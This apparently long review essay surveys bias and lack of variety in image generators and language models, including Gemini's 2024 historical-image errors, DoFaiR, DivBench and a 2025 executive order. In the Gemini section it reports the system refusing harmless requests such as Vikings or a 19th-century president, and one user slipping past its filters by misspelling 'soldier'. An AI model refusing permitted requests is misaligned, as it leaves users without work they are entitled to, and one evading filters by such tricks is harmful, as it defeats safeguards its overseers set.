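In 2025, OpenAI said it would use entropy and the share of prompts with mixed results as key measures of its progress on gender. Its next two published safety reports on image generation, the card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), cover sexual, violent and hateful content, biological risks and watermarking. Neither includes tests of how the systems represent people. OpenAI may still run such tests internally, but readers can't tell from the cards whether the 46% has risen.

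Outside researchers have tested some of the systems released in between. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, also known as Nano Banana. Each model received each of four prompts 400 times, for a total of 3,200 pictures. The prompts were "a human being", "an individual", "a person" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Software then classified the people by apparent gender and race.

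| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

These results show directly that a pooled split can look balanced even when the splits for individual prompts are uneven, which has to be inferred from OpenAI's results. GPT Image 1.5's pooled split has an entropy of 0.87, which looks fairly balanced, but the average over the four prompts is 0.57. Pooling the two models as well gives 38.5% men and an entropy of 0.96, close to that of an even split, but the average over the eight combinations of model and prompt is only 0.43.

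The differences are especially hard to justify because the four phrases mean nearly the same thing. No fact about the world explains why "a human being" should be a man and "someone" a woman, whereas a model that draws mechanics as men and nurses as women at least reflects a pattern in the workforce. Google's model also shows that the default isn't always male.

The software classified about 96% of the people as white for both models, and it classified no one in 1,600 pictures from Google's model as Black or Asian. It may have missed some variety, since Google's model drew noticeably darker skin than OpenAI's, although Balestri attributes part of that difference to makeup. In OpenAI's test, 4o drew white people 67% of the time, but that test used different prompts, including occupations, and may have sorted people into races differently, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's systems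 got worse after 4o.

Tests of occupations still find mostly men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) gave Midjourney, another widely used image generator, prompts for 67 occupations without mentioning gender. Midjourney drew a man in 73.9% of 134 pictures. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the work instead. But each prompt produced only one picture, so the results can't show whether Midjourney sometimes draws women for every job or always draws women for a few jobs.

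The language of the prompt also affects bias. *BAFIS* (2026) compares English and German prompts for occupations on several models. Gender bias was lower in German for every category of job except service and hospitality, while ethnic bias was higher. A developer who tests only in English could therefore underestimate the ethnic bias that German speakers see, or overestimate the gender bias.

A prompt can also leave open details other than gender and race. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Most of their prompts gave an ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation, and none mentioned looks. The researchers then asked 550 American adults to rate a sample of the faces, mixed with photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7.

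The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough faces in the sample scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points, with GPT Image 2 scoring 1.81 points higher. Someone who asks for a pharmacist still gets an unusually good-looking one, even after specifying her ethnicity.

On two automated measures of attractiveness, the generated faces scored higher on average than the photographs but also varied more, so this is a different fault from drawing the same face every time. A measure of spread such as entropy wouldn't detect it, because a set of pictures can be varied and still be unrepresentative.

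The error also depends on what the user specifies. On the same two measures, every generator made white people more attractive than Black people. Some of that gap could come from the measures, since photographs of white people also scored higher, but the gap was roughly two to three times as large in generated pictures. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on overall attractiveness because the automated scores agree only moderately with human ratings.

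### Where the defaults come from

A doctor's gender attracts more attention than the shape of a cookie, but image models treat cookies in much the same way. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measured how 12 models fill in details for 100 everyday things, such as a teapot, a suitcase and a bear. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes six prompts for each thing. Three are ordinary, such as "a cookie during Christmas festivities", and three are strange, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". The image model draws each one 100 times.
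2. The language model lists details that could vary, such as shape, and the possible values, such as round or square.
3. It looks at each picture and records which value appears.
4. The researchers calculate the entropy and scale it to run from 0 to 1.

In a check on 1,000 pictures, the language model's answers matched the majority of three human judges 90.2% of the time.

Pooling prompts hides repetition for objects, as it does for people. The average score was 0.57 when the researchers pooled all six prompts for a thing, and 0.44 for single prompts. Even in the pooled pictures, 39% to 56% of the details, depending on the model, had the same value at least 80% of the time. For example, 98% of cookies were round. The model FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 for "a princess at a children's party" and consistently drew a white princess in a dress and tiara.

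Rassin and colleagues trace these defaults to the same caption problem that affects pictures of CEOs. People write "banana" when the banana is yellow and add a colour when it isn't, a habit known as reporting bias. As a result, the model draws yellow bananas when a prompt gives no colour.

To test the idea, the researchers searched LAION, a large public collection of captioned pictures, for captions that mention a thing without giving the detail in question. They gave these captions to three early versions of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION and compared the results with the original pictures. They measured the difference by total variation distance, the share of one set that would have to change to match the proportions in the other. The distance was between 0.10 and 0.13, so the models reproduced the proportions closely. For prompts that weren't in LAION, it was still only 0.17 or 0.18.

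This is good evidence that the models copy the proportions found in pictures with bare captions. It is weaker evidence for reporting bias, because that explanation requires these pictures to be less varied than pictures of the same thing in general, and the experiment didn't compare the two.

Captions also can't fully explain the newer models' scores. The three versions of Stable Diffusion that the researchers compared with LAION were among the most varied of the 12 models, scoring 0.63 or 0.64. The newer Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev both scored 0.47, but the researchers didn't compare either with its training data. Larger models tended to be less varied, though with so few models the researchers draw no conclusion about the cause.

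There are at least two other possible reasons. Alvero and colleagues point out that developers filter their training pictures and tune their models towards results that users find appealing. If most users prefer the same kind of princess, this tuning could make other kinds rarer. The older models' variety may also have come partly from following prompts loosely, since the models that more often failed to draw the requested object also scored higher for variety. A developer who makes a model follow prompts more closely might then unintentionally narrow the range of details that the prompt leaves open.

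### When a diffusion model settles a detail

Training explains why round cookies are more likely than square ones, but each picture must show one particular cookie. In a diffusion model, the starting noise supplies what the prompt leaves out, as *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes. If nearly every pattern of noise leads to a round cookie, pressing "regenerate" will change many small details, but the cookie will still be round.

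The model doesn't settle every detail of a picture at once. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which refines a picture in 28 steps. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the image model's internal activity partway through. For the prompt "capital letter a", a question might be what colour the letter will be. They used about 2.5 million questions and answers for training, then tested the system on 1,000 new pictures after steps 6, 13 and 21.

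Answers about details given in the prompt were about equally accurate at all three steps. Answers about unstated details tended to improve as the picture developed. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while clothing, hair, colours and textures became much easier to read later. At step 6, the system could sometimes identify details still too blurred to see in the picture.

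*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar order in Stable Diffusion 1.5 using a different method. Broad features such as "in the snow" tended to settle early, and smaller ones such as "wearing a hat" later.

Neither experiment shows when a model settles on a person's gender. Build and posture are part of the general layout, while hair and clothing come later, so this may not happen at a single moment. A wrong answer at step 6 is also hard to interpret, because the detail might not exist yet or the language model might be unable to read it.

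Yamamoto and colleagues changed some details of generated pictures by altering a small part of the image model. They ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door, and replaced the output of selected components in one run with their output from the other. Replacing 32 of the 1,375 components they examined changed the intended detail 86% of the time, compared with about 13% for components chosen at random. This suggests that developers could eventually vary one detail without rewriting the prompt, although the researchers tested features such as door colour and drawing style, not gender or race.

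Their results also may not apply to 4o image generation, which isn't a diffusion model. OpenAI describes it as autoregressive, meaning it produces its output piece by piece, as a language model does. An early piece that makes a doctor look like a man would affect all the later ones, much as the word "his" affects the rest of a sentence.

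## A range where the facts fix the answer: images

Google tuned Gemini to draw a range of people. Gemini began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, and Google turned the feature off three weeks later because it had also varied people whose appearance was a matter of historical record.

### Three weeks in February 2024

The first complaints were about images of present-day people. A former Google employee posted Gemini's results for "a Swedish woman", "an American woman" and similar requests, and wrote that it was hard to get the system to acknowledge white people. Robertson's *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* says that right-wing accounts on X took up the complaint and asked for images of historical figures. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* reports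 that Gemini's filters blocked some requests for Nazi soldiers, but one user got past them by misspelling "soldier".

| Request | What Gemini drew |
|---|---|
| "an American woman" | Mostly or only women of colour in the posts; two white-looking women in Robertson's results |
| "a German soldier from 1943" | A white man, a Black man and an Asian woman in one set |
| "a US senator from the 1800s" | Three women of colour and an Asian American man |
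| "the founding fathers" | Mostly people of colour in the posts; almost only white men in Robertson's results |
| A pope | Women, and people of colour |

On 21 February 2024, Google apologised for inaccuracies in some of Gemini's historical pictures. The next day it stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, while critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gave the company's explanation on 23 February. Google said that it has users all over the world, so people who ask for football players or someone walking a dog probably want a range of people. But in tuning Gemini to show that range, it had missed cases that should "clearly not show a range".

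Raghavan also admitted that Gemini had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. It wouldn't draw Vikings for one of Robertson's colleagues, and it refused Robertson's request for "an American president from the 1800s". Few historical requests are easier, since about two dozen men qualify, all of them white, and portraits of every one survive.

Raghavan didn't say what the tuning consisted of. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* blamed prompt rewriting, which is how OpenAI had added variety to DALL·E 2 in 2022. Gemini's reply about the senators fits that explanation, because it used the word "diverse" when the user hadn't. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's Imagine was also criticized for depicting the founding fathers as racially diverse.

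### Bias, or a rule that ignored context

Many critics took the pictures as proof that Google was hostile to white people. House Republicans reposted the New York Post's story with the caption "Joe Biden's America", and some of the accounts Robertson saw alleged a conspiracy. The Australian Academy of the Humanities thought conservative commentators had seized on technical inaccuracies to accuse Google of an ideological agenda. Other critics shared Google's aim. One person who posted the images of German soldiers wrote that showing diversity is good in certain cases and objected only to Gemini's lack of nuance.

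A rule that adds variety to every request for a person would produce Black and Asian soldiers in Wehrmacht uniform. The images are hard to explain as favouritism, because someone who wanted to flatter Black and Asian people would be unlikely to show them that way. Google is still responsible, since it chose the rule and evidently didn't test it on enough historical requests.

The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* describes how Gemini seemed to resist drawing white people even when users pressed it. A general tendency toward variety doesn't explain that either, but overcautious filters might, if they treated any mention of race as sensitive. Google published no figures showing whether Gemini refused requests for images of other groups as often.

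Screenshots can't show how common these images were, because people post the striking ones. About 58% of Americans are white and not Hispanic. If Gemini had matched the population exactly, about 3% (0.42⁴) of its sets of four American women would still have included no one from that group. Ten thousand requests would have produced about three hundred such sets for people to post. The images of German soldiers are better evidence of a mismatch, because a system that matched the army of 1943 would almost never produce even one set like that.

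The Atlantic's article also asks whether there is any right way to generate fake pictures of Nazis. An accurate fake is more useful to a forger or propagandist than an absurd one, so a company might reasonably decline to generate any such pictures. But if its system does draw the soldier, it still has to draw him as he would have looked.

### Why the article doesn't sort the cases

Raghavan's phrase "clearly not show a range" leaves open what makes a case clear, and the grammar of a request is little help in deciding. "A German soldier from 1943", "a US senator from the 1800s" and "a pope" are all grammatically unspecific, like "a CEO". Of the historical requests in the table, only "the founding fathers" names particular people.

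So a system that varied people after "a" and kept them fixed after "the" would make both mistakes. It would still draw Asian women in the Wehrmacht, and it would treat "the baker" in an imagined village street as a real person.

The request for a soldier differs from the request for a CEO because it specifies "German" and "from 1943", and facts about the people who fit that description are known from history. The prompt gives only the description, so a system has to get the historical facts from somewhere else.

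*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) lists three grounds for treating a person's gender or race as fixed. The first is the meaning of a word, such as "actress", which specifies gender. The second is a rule, such as the Catholic Church's rule that popes are men. The third is a well-documented record, such as the fact that no woman has been president of the United States.

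Some of these grounds could change more easily than others. The Church could change its rule, and one election could end the unbroken line of male presidents. That record also doesn't determine the gender of "a US president in 2060", so that request is open.

Raghavan's examples combine two different tasks. The system only has to follow the words for "a Black teacher in a classroom", because the user has stated the race, but for a person in a historical setting it has to supply what the user left out. Friedrich and colleagues observed that image models tended to do better when the words made the attribute explicit, as "firewoman" does, than with a word like "pope".

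Wrong pictures of founders and of soldiers also need different corrections. An invented soldier can have any plausible face, but the founders were particular men, and a picture that corrected only their race would still show other people. The men in Robertson's pictures only vaguely resembled Jefferson and the others.

### Real exceptions

Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, represented Mississippi in the US Senate in the 1870s. An accurate picture of a US senator from the 1800s can therefore show a Black man but not a woman, since no woman served until 1922.

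Revels and Bruce were two men among many hundreds, though. A system that put a Black senator in every set of four images would suggest that Black senators were common in a century when most Black Americans couldn't vote. Robertson similarly objected that Gemini's images of senators erased a real history of discrimination. A system that never drew a Black senator would leave out Revels and Bruce. Drawing senators in their true proportions avoids both errors, but hardly any user would see either man, so a teacher preparing a lesson on Reconstruction should ask for Revels by name.

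The German army of 1943 had exceptions too, such as the Indian Legion, which recruited largely from prisoners of war captured in North Africa. A picture of one of its men in German uniform would be accurate, but few people would describe him as "a German soldier", and without a caption the picture would look like Gemini's mistake.

The facts fix a pope's gender but not his origin, so the objection that some of Gemini's popes were women is much stronger than the objection that some weren't white. Still, no pope has yet come from East Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, so a set of images showing only popes from those regions would be a poor guide to history.

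Groups were sometimes more varied than their popular image. Black women, including Ida B. Wells, campaigned for women's right to vote in the United States, so a picture that shows only white suffragists leaves out people who were there. In a user study, *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) compared an ordinary image generator with one that added diversity. Some participants preferred the second because its pictures seemed truer to the subject. The paper cites the suffragette movement as a case where a diverse picture brought out part of a complex history without hiding the movement's racism.

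The paper concludes that it is too restrictive to assume that making a system's images more diverse always makes them less accurate. That is right about the suffragists, because the added people really belonged to the movement, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between diversity and accuracy in images of the Wehrmacht.

### Deliberate departures and stereotypes

The musical *Hamilton* cast mostly Black, Latino and Asian American actors as the founding fathers and the people around them. Audiences didn't take the casting as a claim about Washington's ancestry, because they knew the show was departing from history on purpose. A portrayal that changes the founders' race therefore isn't always a mistake, but a user who types only "the founding fathers" hasn't chosen that change.

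OpenAI follows this principle for 4o image generation. If a user specifies someone's race or gender, the company expects the model to comply, even if the result is historically inaccurate. A request for the founding fathers as Black women should produce Black women. The picture may still mislead someone who sees it without the request, which is a reason to caption it but not to draw something else.

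"A stereotypical Indian person", one of OpenAI's test prompts, is a harder case. OpenAI treats it as well specified and counts a change of race as an error. That seems right, since few users would expect the person to look European, but the answer depends on what people believe about Indians as well as on what Indians are like. Similarly, "a stereotypical Viking" calls for a horned helmet, but "a Viking" doesn't, because real Vikings didn't wear them.

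The word "stereotypical" also allows a range of answers, since one user might picture a software engineer, another a bride in a red sari and another a holy man. OpenAI says that its test prompts should yield no variation because realistic depictions of their subjects are demographically uniform. For this prompt, that is plausible for race but not for gender or skin tone.

### DoFaiR and the repair that looks things up

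Because Gemini was paused, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) couldn't include it in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, so they tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names a historical event and a group of people who took part, and records which races or genders were involved and which was the most common.

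The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, then labelled them using passages from Wikipedia. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked each image model to show the faces of representative members of each group. They then repeated the request, adding either an instruction to show people from diverse racial groups or a condition, roughly that anyone can have the role regardless of skin colour or race. Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups.

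The main score is the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly includes or correctly leaves out. Suppose that a picture of the founding fathers shows white and Black men. It is right to include white people, wrong to include Black people and right to leave out the other five groups, so it scores 6/7, or 86%. These are the average scores for race:

| Instructions added to the request | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | DALL·E 3 |
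|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| "Regardless of race" | 60.8% | 56.4% |
| "Diverse racial groups", plus retrieved facts | Not tested | 68.6% |
| "Regardless of race", plus retrieved facts | Not tested | 69.5% |

Both instructions made both models less accurate. DALL·E 3's accuracy fell more, perhaps because it follows instructions more closely. But most of the error was present without the instructions. DALL·E 3 got about 4.5 of the seven groups right without an added instruction and about 4.0 with one. Even without one, its pictures showed on average 1.3 more racial groups than had really been involved, and the instructions raised that to 2.0 or 2.2.

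Some of the original error may come from DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting, which Baum and Villasenor found adding the word "diverse" to requests for groups. Wan and colleagues used the model's default settings, so their plain requests may have been rewritten before reaching the image model. The software that classified the faces will also have made mistakes.

The score penalizes the worst errors only lightly. A picture in which every founding father is Black is wrong about two groups and right about five, so it scores 71%, above DALL·E 3's average on plain requests. A picture that adds Black and East Asian men to the white ones makes a different mistake but also scores 71%. A companion measure in the paper distinguishes these cases, and it also fell when the researchers added the instructions.

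The paper's most striking figure is a 182% increase in the gap between the diversity in the pictures and in history. This matches the average of two DALL·E 3 results, a 57% increase for race and a 307% increase for gender. The race results are safer to rely on because the gender results include a row of four numbers that is identical for the two models, which may be a copying error.

The repair puts a step before the drawing:

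1. The system searches Wikipedia for the race or gender of the people who took part in the event.
2. A language model reads the passages and works out who was there.
3. The system adds these facts to the image prompt, alongside the instruction to be diverse.

This more than recovered the lost accuracy, and the surplus fell to about one group. Using facts from the language model's memory worked less well than looking them up, with scores of 66.1% and 60.9% for the two instructions. Telling the language model to think step by step only roughly restored the original accuracy because, in the researchers' examples, the diversity instruction could lead it to plan ways of changing the facts even when it had worked out that only men took part.

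DoFaiR can't show whether the repair leaves enough variety in responses to other requests, because every entry concerns people who took part in a real event. A system that looked up the facts but also produced a narrower range of images for the prompt "a CEO" would score no worse on this test.

### Later tests

Friedrich and colleagues tested for both mistakes at once in July 2025. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 subjects: 20 open ones such as "CEO" and "farmer", 20 with a fixed gender such as "pope", and 20 with a fixed race such as "samurai". Nine image models drew each subject 100 times. Two measures then compare the attributes that appear with the ones that should:

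precision = correct attributes shown ÷ all attributes shown

recall = correct attributes shown ÷ all correct attributes

If a model draws both men and women for "pope", only one of the two genders it shows is correct, so its precision for gender is 1/2. Gemini's mistake was this kind of low precision. If a model follows the stereotype and draws only men for "CEO", its precision is 1 but its recall is 1/2, because women are missing.

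Nearly all the models had high precision, including DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 3. The exception was Adobe Firefly, which also had the highest recall. So about a year and a half after the Gemini episode, too little variety was a much more common fault than too much.

The researchers then tried to fix Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering it at random towards men, women and different races increased variety but also altered subjects like the pope. They did better by first asking a language model several times which genders and races fit the subject, and taking the majority answer. Adding that answer to the prompt produced the best precision and recall, ahead of Firefly on both. This method was prompt rewriting, which Platformer blamed for Gemini's failure, with an added check on the subject.

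DivBench treats some answers as more definite than they should be. It assigns a race to "conquistador", for example, but Juan Garrido, an African-born conquistador, took part in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. A model that drew him accurately would presumably lose marks. With only 60 subjects, a few doubtful ones matter, though Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are simplifications.

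OpenAI's test from March 2025 covers only subjects whose race or gender the company considers fixed, such as the founding fathers. It measures how often the people in the pictures have the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation scored 97%. OpenAI considers the test saturated, but it published neither the prompts nor the results for each one, so readers can't tell whether the remaining errors are spread across all the subjects or concentrated in one.

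In the same report, 4o also drew more varied people than DALL·E 3 for open requests such as "a doctor". This is consistent with *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), which proves a trade-off between factuality and fairness. A trade-off of this kind is easiest to see within a single request. If only men are correct for "a pope", a model that draws 90% men is 90% accurate and its results have an entropy of 0.47. Raising the entropy to 1, an even split, would cut its accuracy to 50%. But a model can still draw only men for "a pope" and an even mix for "a CEO", and 4o moved in that direction.

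A date restricts objects as well as people. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) had three open models draw 30,000 pictures of a person doing one of 100 everyday activities in one of ten periods from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first. Some showed headphones in the eighteenth century or a laptop in the 1930s. "The eighteenth century" rules out headphones, but without a place it barely narrows down a person's race, since most people then, as now, lived in Asia.

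The models also applied the date to the style of the picture, when it described only the scene. Stable Diffusion XL made 93% of its seventeenth-century scenes look like engravings, though the prompts didn't ask for any style. When the researchers asked for photorealism, the figure fell only to 83%. The caption problem may be the reason, because most pictures of seventeenth-century life in a training collection are likely to be old.

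### The executive order

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order citing "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings". The order doesn't name Gemini, but the description fits the Gemini pictures.

The order calls all of these "historical figures", a term that fits the founders best. They were real people, whose race and sex a picture can change. An invented Viking has no race or sex until the model draws him, so the complaint about his picture is that it is implausible.

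Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" includes prioritising historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" means developers mustn't deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

These terms only loosely fit the problem with images. The order defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so its binding terms don't cover a separate image model such as Imagen 2. They could cover a language model that rewrites requests before an image model draws them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's guidance, tells agencies to apply the guidance to image tools "where practicable", and only when deciding what documents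 to request.

The order also doesn't distinguish between a varied set of CEOs and a varied set of Vikings. Its description of diversity, equity and inclusion includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and isn't limited to historical subjects. On a broad reading, that would count against a system that deliberately makes half the doctors it draws women. A developer could show users the rewritten prompt and answer that the order permits judgements that users can readily see.

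Vought's guidance, issued on 11 December 2025, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Sellers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a model or system card, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and bias test results. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

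Two agencies turned the policy into contract language in October 2026. The Pentagon told purchasing officials in a 20 October memo that compliance was mandatory, and gave them templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, softened its version after companies objected. Its clause took effect on 19 October and requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause drops the ban on ideological judgements, although the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". It also replaces the order's "historical accuracy" with "accuracy".

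Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the budget office's guidance as in force. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

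## The same two mistakes in text

Language models, which the executive order does cover, make the same two mistakes as image generators. The mistakes are harder to spot in text because a sentence can leave out details that a picture has to show.

A text can leave out a detail, as "The doctor put down the chart" leaves out the doctor's gender. It can also list several options or state a proportion, such as "about half of British doctors are women".

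None of these approaches always works. A long story that never reveals a doctor's gender soon becomes awkward, and German has separate everyday words for a male and a female doctor. Translation can also force a choice that the original avoided. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) describes Google Translate's solution of showing the user both translations.

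Some language models give several answers even when the user asks for one. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 answers to "Write a metaphor about time" from 15 models. Of these answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and most of those came from five models. The models compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which appeared only in these lists. A user who gets a single metaphor is therefore much less likely to see an unusual one.

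### What counts as a different answer

Two stories in different words can be the same story, while two solutions to a mathematical problem can differ usefully even though they reach the same result. The eight categories of Jain and colleagues, in the version revised in April 2026, specify what should vary for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" | At most the wording |
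| Many correct answers | "Name one Spanish-speaking country." | The answer |
| Random choice | "Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice." | The option |
| Problem with one solution | "How many divisors does 196 have?" | The method |
| Problem or design with many solutions | Designing a comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution or the method |
| Encyclopedia question | "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" | The factual perspective |
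| Creative writing | "Tell me a riddle." | Elements such as tone, genre and plot |
| Advice or opinion | "What is a good Mother's day gift?" | The view |

To check these criteria, the researchers showed 22 people 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. Eleven people judged whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different. The other eleven made the same judgement using the criterion for that kind of task. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the criteria mostly match what people notice without them. The study covered seven of the eight categories, with 15 pairs each, and left out mathematical problems because the annotators lacked the training to judge them.

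Language models that used the criteria also agreed closely with the people who hadn't seen the criteria, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The best general-purpose measure, which compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), reached 0.78. But much of the models' lead comes from easy categories, where the question is whether two answers name the same country. For creative writing, the embedding measure scored 0.79 and beat two of the three models. The people in the study also judged only whether two answers differed, not whether anybody would want them to.

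Jain and colleagues then used the categories to produce better sets of answers, in two steps:

1. A language model assigns the request to a category.
2. The system adds an instruction about what to vary. For a riddle, the instruction is to change elements such as tone, genre and point of view. For a question with one correct answer, it is to keep the answer the same.

The model either writes several answers in one reply or writes them one at a time with the earlier ones in view. Either way, it can avoid repeating itself, which it can't do with resampling.

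The researchers tested this on 344 requests, with five models giving five answers to each. For questions with one correct answer, high temperatures and general instructions to give different responses produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the two-step method, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave a single answer. For design, encyclopedia, creative and advice tasks, all five models produced more variety with the specific instructions than with the general ones. For mathematical problems, the specific instructions produced two or three methods per set, while the general ones did not vary the method. The specific instructions made no significant difference for naming a country or rolling a die, where it is obvious what should vary.

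Increasing variety lowered quality only slightly when language models graded the answers against a checklist written for each request. The drop looked much larger when the researchers measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general-purpose scoring model. Part of the supposed trade-off between variety and quality may therefore come from measuring both badly.

The result for questions with one correct answer is less impressive than it sounds, because the added instruction says that the answer "should remain the same", and a model can comply by repeating a wrong answer. Nearly all of these questions came from SimpleQA, a set that GPT-4o answers correctly less than 40% of the time. In a separate check, the method mostly preserved accuracy and sometimes improved it. But the instruction also removes the conflicting answers that would otherwise show a user that the model is unsure.

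The method also depends on the model categorizing the request correctly in the first step. The three commercial models did this for 82% to 86% of requests, but Llama 3.1 8B did it for only 56% and Mistral 7B for 46%. If a model puts "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" under "many correct answers", the next instruction will be to give several different countries.

### How often models repeat themselves

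In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured repetition with 1,100 requests that should have many answers, 100 they wrote themselves and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Twenty models answered each request ten times. A classifier then grouped the answers, treating two as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names counted as the same story.

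The benchmark also has a score that combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer, the user asks for another with probability p = 0.8. If uᵢ is the quality of answer i out of ten, and a repeated answer counts as zero, then

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹uᵢ

A model that gives the same answer ten times scores only 2.0, even if that answer is worth 9 out of 10, while a model that gives ten different answers worth 5 each scores 5.

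| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Within a family, smaller models tended to give more varied answers, but that didn't always make them more useful. The smallest Llama had the most variety of all 20 models, but its utility was low because many of its answers were poor. The classifier agreed with people on only 79% of test pairs, so the counts are approximate, and all of these models are now old.

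Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 requests they had written. Their answers varied more than those of most of the models, even though they all worked or studied at the same university and so probably thought more alike than people in general.

Different models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real users and studied 100 of them closely. They drew 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and compared the answers' embeddings on a similarity scale where 1 means practically identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, though both came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

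These similarities show that the models converge, but much less than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, which they offer only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that express different ideas. The typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, because both answers share a topic, a language and a style. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which used a sampling method meant to add variety.

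The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled answers from 43 of the original models, they found the river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. That contradicts the description of two groups but makes the repetition look worse. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

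None of this shows that people would write more varied metaphors for time, since they have long compared it to a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but dropped the data because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. *NoveltyBench* includes a human comparison that suggests models repeat themselves more than people do, but it covers only eight people.

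Rewording the request helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Recurring names

Language models often reuse the same names for fictional characters, such as Elara. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured this pattern in 44,782 stories by 20 models, written in English, Spanish, French and German. On average, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters.

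The main score in the study is the probability that two characters, picked at random from one model's stories, share a name. If N is the number of characters and cᵢ is the number with name i, it is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

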